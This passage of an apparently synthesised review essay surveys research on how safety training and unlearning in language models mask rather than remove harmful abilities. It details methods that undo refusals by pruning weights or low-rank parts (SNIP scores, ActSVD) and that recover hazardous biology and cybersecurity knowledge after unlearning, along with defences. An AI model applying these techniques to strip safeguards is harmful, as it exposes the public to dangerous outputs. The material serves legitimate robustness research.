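Lee and colleagues' other two claims hold up. Yang and colleagues again found that value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, this time in all four models, and their results suggest the change is even more spread out than Lee and colleagues thought. They conclude that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. The evidence for masking is good, at least in GPT-2, but the idea that a disruption anywhere would be enough is a conjecture.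 *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still cites the finding that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors without removing them. Its own attempt to unlearn toxicity with a method like RMU worked poorly, which led to an objective that acts on several layers at once.

Lee and colleagues had asked whether training could eliminate the toxic regions instead of bypassing them. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) attempted something close to this by training models until a small classifier had trouble telling the hidden states of toxic continuations from those of harmless ones. Like DPO and NPO, this method changed activations most in the neurons that point most strongly towards or away from toxicity. The toxic neurons therefore change more than most, though there are too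 few of them to account for much of the total change. The new method changed them far more than DPO or NPO did.

The new method withstood fine-tuning better than DPO, but it had no advantage against an attack on the hidden states. GPT-2 medium originally had a toxicity score of 0.513 on prompts from the same collection that Lee and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the score from 0.206 to 0.294 after the new method and from 0.224 to 0.357 after DPO, recovering 29% and 46% of the lost toxicity. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues instead cancelled the direction in which each method had shifted the hidden states, the model recovered 33% after the new method and 31% after DPO.

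## Refusal training in Llama 2: safety concentrated in about 3% of weights

Lee and colleagues found that the change that kept GPT-2's toxicity down was spread over nearly every weight, so there was no small group to delete. A month later, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a group in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2, open models from Meta with extensive safety training. Deleting less than 3% of the smaller model's weights undid most of its refusals. They suggested that the size of this set could measure how brittle a model's safety is.

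Llama 2 presumably still contains most of the information it was trained not to give. It is therefore a useful reference case for how the pruning test turns out when knowledge has almost certainly been suppressed rather than removed. Łucki and colleagues later applied the same scoring method to unlearned models.

### Scoring weights by their effect on refusals

Wei and colleagues call a single entry of a weight matrix a "neuron". To find the ones that matter for safety, they collected refusals that the 7B model had given to harmful instructions and computed the loss $L$ on them, which is high when the model finds its own refusal improbable. Each weight $W$ then gets a SNIP score, named after an earlier pruning method:

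$$\left|\,W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\,\right|$$

This is the product that Jain and colleagues used, apart from the absolute value. It estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 scores 0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss on refusals by about 0.1. The estimate is linear and treats each weight separately, so it ignores interactions among millions of deletions.

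Jain and colleagues kept the sign of each weight's score and deleted only weights that obstructed the old ability. This study uses the absolute value, so a weight scores high if it affects refusals in either direction, and the critical set can include weights whose deletion would make refusals more likely. Deleting the sets in this study is therefore enough to undo refusals, but smaller sets would probably work too.

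Any harmful knowledge in the pruned model's answers must have been in the model before pruning, because the scores used to choose the weights came from refusals and ordinary answers, not harmful ones. In the counting models, the choice of which rows to delete carried too little information to teach the model anything. That argument doesn't apply here, since specifying 3% of nearly seven billion weights takes more than a billion bits.

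### Separating safety from general ability

Refusing a request depends on a model's general abilities. To refuse to explain how to commit fraud, for example, a model has to process the request as one for instructions, classify fraud as illegal and write a refusal. Many of the weights with high safety scores are therefore also needed for other tasks.

When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring safety weights without allowing for this, the 7B model lost its safety completely, but its utility also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They measured utility as average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning. Three of the tests offer two options and the others usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375, and the model without those weights did no better than that.

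To separate safety from utility at the level of individual weights, they used set difference. They computed a second set of scores on ordinary instructions and answers, then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for utility.

For ranks they introduced a method called ActSVD. An ordinary SVD orders the parts of a matrix by strength, whatever the input. ActSVD instead looks at the matrix's outputs while the model processes a particular kind of response, and finds the output directions that carry most of the signal. Applied to refusals it gives a set of safety directions, and applied to ordinary answers a set of utility directions. The part of the matrix to remove is then

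$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W,$$

where $\Pi^s$ keeps only what the matrix writes in the safety directions and $I-\Pi^u$ takes out whatever lies in the utility directions. If refusals relied on a direction pointing north-east and ordinary answers on one pointing east, this would remove only the northward part. (Here $\Delta W$ is the part being subtracted, and not the difference that training made.)

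The separation matters even for a single rank. Removing only the top safety direction from each matrix, without the projection, lowered accuracy to 0.38.

### What the removals did

Wei and colleagues tested each altered model on 100 harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. In ordinary use, the attack success rate for the intact 7B model was zero. They also tried adding text that other researchers' methods had optimised to defeat refusals. In another attack, they sampled five answers and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained no refusal phrase.

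| Removed from the 7B model | Success, ordinary use | Success, added text | Success, repeated sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 2.10% of weights | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| At most 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| At most 96 of 4,096 ranks | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

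The column for ordinary use is the clearest measure of the effect of removing weights, because the two attacks have some success even on the intact 7B model. Wei and colleagues also ran the attacks without the system prompt, the standing instruction that normally precedes a conversation. In ordinary use, the model still refused most harmful requests with less than 1% of its weights removed.

Removing over 2% of the weights undid most refusals, but "utility largely kept" is generous. Accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51, a loss of about a third of the model's accuracy above the guessing rate. Three percent of this model is about 200 million weights, a much larger share than the rows that Jain and colleagues deleted or the seven keys that Lee and colleagues enlarged.

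The low-rank result is more striking because the change barely reduced accuracy. A change of rank six in every matrix of the network would take only about 15 million numbers to specify, or 0.2% of the model's size. But low-rank changes worked less well in the 13B model. Those that kept accuracy at 0.60 or more had success rates of only 0.30 to 0.41 in ordinary use, and the one that reached a success rate of 0.91 lowered accuracy to 0.52. Deleting individual weights worked about as well as before. Removing 1.7% of them gave a success rate of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.54.

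### What a missing refusal phrase can't show

Searching for refusal phrases takes little compute, but it only detects whether the model declined, not whether its answer was harmful. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so it counts as a failure to refuse. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the top safety weights without separating them from the weights needed for general ability can leave a model unable to write grammatically, so the "complete loss of safety" may partly reflect damage to the model's language ability.

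A phrase search can also count too many refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, and found that it increasingly apologised for not understanding the question. These apologies rose from none of its answers to 46% after the largest intervention. A phrase search would count them as refusals, but Huang and colleagues read them as a sign of incoherence.

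Gibberish probably doesn't explain the drop in refusals after the low-rank changes to the 7B model, since the model kept its full accuracy on the six tests. It is reasonable to conclude that these changes removed the refusals and left general ability intact. The scoring doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or useful, which would be the main question when judging unlearning.

### Where the critical weights are

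Wei and colleagues also tried linear probes, a more familiar way of locating a behaviour. For each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, which move information between word positions, they trained a probe to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones using only that head's output. About half of the probes were more than 95% accurate, and the worst was 78% accurate.

Deleting the heads with the most accurate probes undid fewer refusals than set difference did, for the same loss of accuracy. Nearly every head encodes whether a request is harmful, so finding this information in a head is weak evidence that refusals depend on that head. Huang and colleagues had more success ranking heads by how strongly each wrote along the "refusal direction", the average difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3, switching off 50 heads chosen this way was enough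 to produce harmful answers, which suggests that refusals do depend on some heads.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the top safety weights overlap with the top utility weights in each layer. The overlap was lower in feed-forward layers than in attention layers, as was the overlap between safety and utility directions. Safety should therefore be easier to separate from general ability in the feed-forward layers.

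*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a feed-forward neuron works on one word position at a time and can't compare words, and argues that such neurons can only transform and stabilise a safety signal already in the hidden state. On this account, attention gathers the evidence that a request is harmful and the feed-forward layers help turn it into a refusal, so damage at either stage could stop the refusal.

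When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores from the 7B model, it became slightly more resistant to both kinds of attack. Random deletion made it less safe and brought accuracy below 0.5 once 10% of the weights were gone. In the 13B model, the benefit appeared with SNIP scores but not with a second score, Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its usual input. The added text is also an unreliable test here, because its designers optimised it against unpruned models and it may not work on pruned ones.

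### Freezing the critical weights

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the training examples are harmless. If safety depends on a few weights, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve it. To test this, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions with a share of its weights frozen, starting with those that score highest for safety. The table gives the attack success rate in ordinary use afterwards.

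| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing 10% of the weights, several times as many as had to be deleted to undo the refusals, made no difference. Freezing 67% lowered the attack success rate from 0.53 to 0.23 after training on 10 examples, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 after 100. Even the benefit at 10 examples may not be specific to safety, because freezing two thirds of any network limits how much training can change it, and the experiment has no control with randomly chosen frozen weights.

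Deleting the critical set of weights stops the refusals, so the original network depends on that set to refuse. But enough training also did so when the set was held fixed, so changing those weights is not the only way to stop the refusals.

In the toy model with an inhibitor, for instance, enlarging the original unit restores the answer just as deleting the inhibitor does, even if the inhibitor is frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning likewise builds new routes around the old safety mechanism, as Lee and colleagues had proposed, but they didn't trace any such route. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning changed the inputs to the frozen weights, so that those weights no longer responded to harmful requests.

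Later experiments show that some kinds of freezing do work. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B model on ten examples designed to change its identity, which raised the jailbreak rate to 99.80%. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced the rate to 79.61%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.15%. Six layers are less than a fifth of the network, far less than the 67% frozen in Wei and colleagues' largest test. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different training examples, but a plausible reason for the difference is that Wei and colleagues chose weights row by row, which scattered the frozen weights across the network and left every layer partly free to change. When the bottom layers are completely frozen, the layers above them keep receiving the same inputs from them for a given prompt.

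In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained only the 10% of weights that matter least for safety. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained this way to classify news articles, attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 15.8% of the time, up from 15.0%. Training a random 10% of the weights instead raised the rate to 25.4%, so the choice of weights mattered here. Accuracy on the news task was about the same either way. These results come from training on ordinary tasks, and someone trying to remove the refusals would have no reason to limit which weights they train.

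### Newer models

Wei and colleagues studied only Llama 2, because few models with strong safety training had public weights at the time. Qi and colleagues have since repeated the basic finding on newer models, using GPT-4o to judge the answers instead of searching for phrases. Their score for each weight multiplies how steeply a judge model's safety rating changes with that weight by how widely such weights typically vary. To check the score, they added random noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights and measured attack success on HarmBench.

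| Model | Intact | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

The random column is a necessary control for the Llama 2 result and shows that damaging random weights on this scale does almost nothing. Safety was also concentrated in the 70-billion-weight model, so size alone does not spread it out. Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, was more resistant. Its feed-forward layers are divided into many "experts", only a few of which are used for each word, and its most important safety weights were in the experts of the late layers. In the conventional models, many of these weights were in the middle layers, particularly in the attention matrices that determine what information a head passes on. This fits with the lower overlap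 in Llama 2's feed-forward layers, because a layer can hold many safety weights even if most of them also support general ability.

These weights may not form a fixed region. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) computed SNIP scores from ten safety datasets and compared the resulting sets of weights in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The weights common to all ten sets made up only 28% to 46% of the weights that appeared in any of them, and 15% to 26% once utility weights were removed. They conclude that the method doesn't find a stable region independent of the dataset.

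That measure is strict because one unusual dataset can shrink the overlap, and ten random sets of this size would share almost nothing. A fairer summary might be that the sets share a stable core, while many other weights in them vary with the examples. Li and colleagues did not test whether deleting each of the ten sets would undo refusals. If every deletion did, that would be further evidence against a single point of failure.

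*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) challenges the rank-level result on different grounds. Ponkshe and colleagues examined five Llama and Qwen models and took the leading directions of the weight difference between each base model and its safety-trained version. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions. Keeping these directions made both kinds of training more effective than keeping random ones. When the training data mixed the two, removing the same directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. They conclude that safety has no linear subspace of its own.

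This doesn't necessarily contradict ActSVD, because the two studies looked at different directions. Wei and colleagues subtracted everything that ordinary answers rely on, while Ponkshe and colleagues took the directions in which training had changed the weights most, whatever their function. Their result is a good reason to doubt that filtering fine-tuning updates can protect a model, but it doesn't show that the low-rank removals in Llama 2 failed.

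### Turning the score round

Two of the Llama 2 study's researchers later helped apply its method to find the weights a model needs to produce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the sign of the SNIP score so that they deleted only weights that support such answers, and they again excluded weights important for ordinary tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled the model's ability to refuse. Deleting random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

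They scored answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives low marks to answers without specific, usable content. With both refusals and harmful generation disabled, the models often produced incoherent text, which a search for refusal phrases would have counted as a successful attack.

Refusing and producing harmful text relied on largely different weights, and damaging either ability left the other mostly intact. The pruned models could also still explain why a request was harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back, though some had the right form but no usable content. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that the pruning disrupted the production of such answers and left much of the knowledge in place, which suggests that pruning can suppress knowledge as well as reveal it.

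Safety training seems to make harmful generation easier to separate from general ability. Among checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B, only those from the preference-training stage (DPO) onwards showed this separation without the help of refusals. In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues tried the same method on factual knowledge and could not separate it from the model's other abilities. Finding a compact set of weights for refusing or complying is therefore no reason to expect one for facts about viruses.

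### Training without a small critical set

Wei and colleagues proposed making the critical regions harder to isolate, and several groups have tried this by disabling the usual safety mechanism during training. Huang and colleagues randomly switched off half of the attention heads while training models on refusals. The trained models' harmfulness rose much more slowly as more heads were removed. Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 65.0% to 63.8%.

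Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026) instead removed the safety-critical neurons gradually, so that preference training had to rebuild the refusals elsewhere. In four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, pruning then had little effect, even when they deleted three times as many neurons as in the original models. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a similar scheme, and *NeuronGuard* (2026) adds that the critical neurons must be re-identified periodically, because the set changes as the weights change.

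Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found a refusal direction, removed it from the hidden states, trained the model to refuse without it, and repeated the process with all earlier directions still removed. Across five models, this cut the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak prompt by 90.3% to 97.3%, and the retrained models had learned several refusal directions that worked independently. The jailbreaks change only the prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about pruning than Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's.

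The critical set in Llama 2 is small because of how developers usually train refusals, and different training can change it. But a larger set doesn't guarantee protection against fine-tuning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning attacks from the scope of their defence, and fine-tuning Llama 2 on a hundred harmless examples undid most refusals without changing two thirds of the weights.

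## Hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B: pruning after unlearning

Unlearning is claimed to remove knowledge from a model, unlike the training Meta used to make Llama 2 refuse harmful requests. Łucki and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Llama 2 study, applied the same pruning method to copies of Zephyr-7B after unlearning. Their study is still the most direct pruning test on unlearned hazardous knowledge. Deleting 0.9% of the weights restored about 70% of the biology accuracy that RMU had removed. The method restored much less after NPO, and on cybersecurity questions it failed to recover knowledge that the model still had.

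### Three treatments of one model

Łucki and colleagues used an RMU model that was already public and trained the NPO and DPO models themselves, using four-option multiple-choice questions that a small version of GPT-4 wrote from the texts supplied with WMDP. NPO alone ruined the model in pilot runs, so they added a term that rewards correct answers to harmless questions.

The DPO model was trained only to refuse, so it presumably retains all the hazardous knowledge. This makes it a useful baseline for how much pruning recovers when no knowledge has been removed.

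They chose which weights to delete by set difference, using SNIP scores on the WMDP forget data and on MMLU. (The paper calls individual weights "neurons".) They tested the model on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, on which the original Zephyr scored 64.4% and random guessing would score 25%.

| Treatment | Weights deleted | Biology before pruning | Biology after pruning | Recovery share | MMLU before pruning | MMLU after pruning |
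|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 70% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| NPO | 2.0% | 29.5% | 40.4% | 31% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| DPO | 2.4% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 62% | 49.7% | 50.4% |

Even the smallest gain, for NPO, is about 139 more correct answers. Random error on a test of this length is around 1.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain that gain.

The results also held when Łucki and colleagues added the markers that normally separate conversation turns, with recovery shares of 65%, 25% and 54%. The check matters because suppression can depend on the format of the question. An early DPO model, trained only with those markers, scored 28.7% with them and 46.8% without them. The final DPO and NPO models were trained on both formats.

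Since pruning recovered only 62% from the DPO model, it seems to miss more than a third of the suppressed knowledge even when it works well. The 70% recovered from the RMU model is therefore about what we would expect if RMU had removed nothing. The 31% recovered from the NPO model is half the DPO figure, which could mean that NPO removed some knowledge or that it suppressed it in a way that pruning can't easily undo. The size of the critical set doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations. NPO's set is smaller than DPO's, but deleting it restored half as much.

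### Do the deleted weights store the knowledge or block it?

The paper describes the deleted weights in two incompatible ways. When explaining the method, it says they "only contribute to storing hazardous knowledge". Deleting such weights should lower the score on hazardous questions, but the score rose. In the discussion, it says the same weights "inhibit" hazardous knowledge, which fits the result much better.

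The absolute value in the SNIP score explains how a search for storage could find inhibitors. In the toy model's inhibitor version, one unit adds 5 to the score of the right option and another subtracts 6, which leaves the right option with a probability of 11%. Take the loss to be minus the logarithm of that probability. A small increase in the right option's score then lowers the loss by 0.89 times as much, so the two units have the products

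$$5\times(-0.89)=-4.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad(-6)\times(-0.89)=+5.3.$$

The negative product means deleting the storing unit would raise the loss, and the positive one means deleting the inhibitor would lower it. SNIP ignores the signs, so it scores the storing unit 4.5 and the inhibitor 5.3 and ranks the inhibitor first. This order doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because an inhibitor has to outweigh the storing unit to hide the answer. Deleting only the inhibitor raises the probability of the right answer to 98%, while deleting both units leaves it at 25%.

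Because the gap between the scores is so small, a slightly misplaced cut-off would delete the knowledge along with the inhibitor. The MMLU scores probably help, because weights that store facts about viruses are likely to be useful for MMLU's general biology questions too, so set difference would spare many of them. An inhibitor that acts only on hazardous topics matters little for MMLU and stays on the list for deletion. Some weights that store knowledge were probably deleted anyway, which might be one reason the RMU model reached 54.0% instead of 64.4%.

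Another possible explanation is that Łucki and colleagues computed the loss on what the treated models wrote, much as Wei and colleagues computed it on the model's own refusals in the Llama 2 study. The weights responsible for the suppression would then score highest, which would resolve the puzzle. Łucki and colleagues report only that they computed the score on the forget set. Their appendix gives details of the other recovery methods but has no entry for pruning.

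Deleting the same weights from the original Zephyr would settle most of this. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge should fall if the weights store that knowledge, and barely change if they act only as inhibitors. The paper reports neither this control nor one that deletes random weights.

The paper also doesn't report where the deleted weights were. RMU changed only three of the model's 32 layers. If the selection took an equal share from every row of every matrix, as in the Llama 2 study, then about nine in ten of the deleted weights were in layers that RMU didn't change. Those weights could still pass on the disturbance from the three altered layers, but most of them were probably irrelevant, so the deleted weights that mattered may have made up well under 0.9% of the model.

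The deletions themselves might also have added some biology knowledge to the model. The scores used to choose weights came from hazardous material here, rather than from refusals and harmless answers as in the Llama 2 study, so the choice of weights could in principle carry some of that material into the model. But the score doesn't reflect whether deleting a weight makes the material more or less probable, so deleting weights this way would be a poor way to add knowledge.

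### Choosing and testing on the same benchmark

Łucki and colleagues used MMLU both to decide which weights to spare and to measure the damage from pruning. They don't say which MMLU questions they used to score the weights, but these may have come from the separate validation set, which they used for another recovery method. Even if the questions were different, this method protects the same ability that MMLU measures, which is answering four-choice exam questions. MMLU would not detect harm to other abilities, such as writing connected text.

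The Llama 2 study gives a rough idea of how much this might matter, because it measured utility on tests unrelated to the data used to choose the weights. Deleting 2.41% of the weights in that study lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, whereas deleting 2.4% of the DPO model's weights raised its MMLU score by 0.7 points. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the table's MMLU column probably understates the general damage by a few points for NPO and DPO. The problem matters less for RMU, because deleting 0.86% of the weights in Llama 2 had no measurable effect on accuracy.

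The recovery result holds despite the choice of benchmark. Sparing the weights that help with multiple-choice exams may well have helped the pruned models answer WMDP questions, which have the same format, but it could not have supplied the missing facts.

### Cybersecurity: a clear miss

Łucki and colleagues present the biology results first because unlearning had a larger effect there. The cybersecurity results, in the appendix, are in some ways more informative. The original model answered 42.6% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions correctly.

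| Treatment | Before pruning | After pruning | Recovery share, pruning | After fine-tuning on five examples | Recovery share, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.7% | 41.8% | 95% | 41.7% | 94% |
| NPO | 32.7% | 33.1% | 4% | 40.0% | 74% |
| DPO | 33.5% | 33.6% | 1% | 40.0% | 71% |

Pruning reversed RMU almost completely but had no effect on the other two methods. Yet fine-tuning the DPO model on five examples from the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to 130 more questions, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning, even though pruning did not reveal it.

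The paper warns that the smaller gap makes the cybersecurity results more volatile, but volatility can't fully explain them. If pruning had worked as well as it did on biology, the DPO model would have gained 5.6 points, about five times the random error. For NPO, too, the 4% can't show whether the knowledge was removed, because on these questions pruning also recovered nothing from a model that had only learned to refuse.

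### Pruning compared with other ways of recovering knowledge

The next table gives the recovery share on the biology questions for each of the paper's methods.

| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Removing directions from hidden states | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Optimised text before the question | 70% | 47% | 58% |
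| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 6% | 26% | 56% |

Pruning was never the strongest method, and for NPO it recovered more than just one other method, reading the intermediate layers. But the 101% for RMU came from comparing its hidden states with those of the original model, and pruning doesn't require the original model. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions using only the RMU model, the best result was 54.6%, almost the same as pruning's 54.0%, and MMLU fell to 53.7%, compared with 56.5% after pruning. Pruning is therefore a reasonable test of RMU for someone who has only the unlearned model.

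The bottom row shows that a negative result can be misleading. Hardly any of the lost answers could be read from the RMU model's intermediate layers, but every other method reversed RMU more easily than it reversed any other treatment.

### Why NPO held up better

RMU's suppression works much like a switch triggered by certain words. Łucki and colleagues examined the model's hidden states for a question containing the word "virulence". Before that word, the hidden states at different positions differed as usual, but from the fragment "vir" onwards they were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.8, because the same noise dominated them all. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this behaviour to a backdoor, where a trigger word sets off a hidden response even in a harmless question. When Łucki and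 colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands but soon produced nonsense.

The RMU model's suppression is located in three layers, which makes it easy to undo. Removing one direction at the last of those layers was enough to bring the model back to 56.7%. For the NPO and DPO models, removing a direction at any single layer gave at most about 38%, so their suppression seems to be spread over more of the network.

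That doesn't explain why pruning recovered twice as much from DPO as from NPO, but the bottom row of the table suggests part of the answer. Reading answers from an intermediate layer recovered over half of the accuracy the DPO model had lost, as if the model worked out the answer and later layers overrode it. The same method recovered much less after NPO, so NPO's changes probably interfere earlier, with the process that produces the answer. Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO and suggest that gradient ascent, on which NPO is based, may be a promising way to remove knowledge.

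NPO's resistance to pruning may come partly from harder training. Łucki and colleagues trained the NPO model with a learning rate ten times that of the DPO model, and for three passes through the data instead of two. In Jain and colleagues' counting models, pruning revealed a removable wrapper after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but sometimes revealed none after fine-tuning at a high one. The experiment with NPO and DPO can't separate the effect of the training settings from that of the objective. A DPO model trained at the higher rate would have been a useful comparison.

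NPO also lowered MMLU accuracy more than RMU did. Accuracy fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, a loss of 18% of the original model's margin over guessing, compared with 3% for RMU. General damage is not enough to explain why NPO resisted recovery, because DPO lost 25% of the margin and most of the knowledge it suppressed still came back.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found a similar drawback when it tested Zephyr-7B on free text instead of multiple choice. The adversarial compression ratio it used compares the length of a passage with that of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. Hazardous passages were harder to extract from the RMU model than from the NPO models. The NPO models also tended to lose knowledge of chemistry, which the unlearning did not target, while RMU left it roughly intact. RMU thus did better than NPO on this measure,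 although pruning reversed it more easily. The two results are compatible because the ratio measures only what prompts can extract, and RMU's noise is good at preventing that kind of extraction.

NPO left most of the hazardous knowledge in the model. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO model on ten questions from the retain set, which by design contains none of the hazardous material, and accuracy rose to 52.7%, recovering two thirds of what unlearning had removed. Pruning had recovered less than half as much. Fine-tuning on a thousand such questions restored all three models to their original accuracy.

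*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise calls plain NPO "highly vulnerable" to retraining on the WMDP biology data. With extra terms in the objective to make retraining harder, accuracy was only 36% after retraining on 60 examples from the forget set. Those examples contain hazardous biology, so retraining may have taught the model some of what it appeared to recover in these tests. The ten harmless questions are better evidence that NPO had left knowledge in the model.

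### Right letters and usable answers

All the accuracies above come from multiple-choice questions, which are a sensible way to test for knowledge but don't show that the model can explain anything. A pruned RMU model that answers 54% correctly might still produce nonsense when asked an open question about a virus. The paper doesn't report what its pruned models write.

The paper does examine this for another recovery method. Łucki and colleagues took 24 optimised texts that restored the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy to varying degrees, placed each before the WMDP questions, and measured how fluent the resulting answers were. Fluency and accuracy rose together up to about 40% accuracy, but above that level the texts that gave the highest accuracy did not always give the most fluent answers. Some texts produced confident, well-formed answers that were wrong. An evaluator who judged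 only fluency would have counted these as successes, and might have missed a model that had recovered the facts but could not express them.

The RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy can be almost fully restored while the model is still far from writing as it used to. On the original model's written continuations of WMDP questions, the RMU model had a perplexity of 2,373, against roughly 1.5 for the original. With specially altered questions, it came within 2.2 percentage points of the original on multiple choice. Its perplexity on the same continuations fell sharply, to 31, but was still some twenty times the original's.

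The pruning result is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge survived RMU, but much weaker evidence that deleting 0.9% of the weights produces a model that could help someone misuse that knowledge.

### Newer unlearning methods

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues applied three of this study's tests to their detoxified models but left out its pruning test.

*Beyond Forgetting* repeats the tests, including set-difference pruning, on eight models unlearned with RMU-style methods. Its other results show why pruning shouldn't be the only test. After fine-tuning on five examples from the biology forget set, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from 25.3% to 63.8%. Two of the eight models stayed below 30%. One of them scored only 47.4% on MMLU after the fine-tuning, so its resistance may have come with a loss of general ability, but the other scored 56.3%.

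Fine-tuning left the second model's cybersecurity accuracy at 25.1%, about the guessing rate, but removing directions from its hidden states raised it to 42.1%. Testing with fine-tuning alone would therefore have made the unlearning look successful.

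## Fictitious authors: ordinary magnitude pruning after unlearning

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero, on the reasoning that a weight near zero contributes little to any output. It requires no text, whereas Łucki and colleagues needed hazardous text to find which weights to delete from Zephyr. Developers use magnitude pruning to save memory and computing time.

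If magnitude pruning restored forgotten facts, that would be strong evidence that unlearning had only suppressed them, because choosing weights by size alone can't add information about the forget set. Recovery could also happen by accident, when a developer tests an unlearned model and then compresses it for release. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that rounding the weights to fewer bits, a related compression step, can have this effect.

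### Deleting up to half the weights

There seem to be no peer-reviewed tests of magnitude pruning on unlearned language models. The most formal evidence comes from two preprints. In *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared full models with models that had half their weights removed, using four unlearning methods. Two of these, UNDIAL and SatImp, are newer than gradient difference and NPO. UNDIAL trains a model to lower the scores of the words it scores highest, and SatImp gives more weight to examples that the model has not yet unlearned.

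The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B on the WMDP questions. The original model scored 64% on biology, 43% on cybersecurity and 58% on MMLU. In each cell, the second number is for the model with half its weights deleted.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Recovery share, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% → 35% | 27% → 36% | 43% → 35% | 26% |
| NPO | 27% → 35% | 31% → 38% | 44% → 38% | 22% |
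| UNDIAL | 35% → 45% | 31% → 40% | 48% → 40% | 34% |
| SatImp | 26% → 33% | 28% → 34% | 54% → 47% | 18% |

General damage can't explain the higher scores on hazardous questions, because it would push accuracy towards the 25% guessing rate, as it did on MMLU. The same pattern appears on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles or Harry Potter books. On the news articles, pruning raised scores for forgotten knowledge by 5 to 12 points, while scores for knowledge the models were meant to keep fell by 7 to 11.

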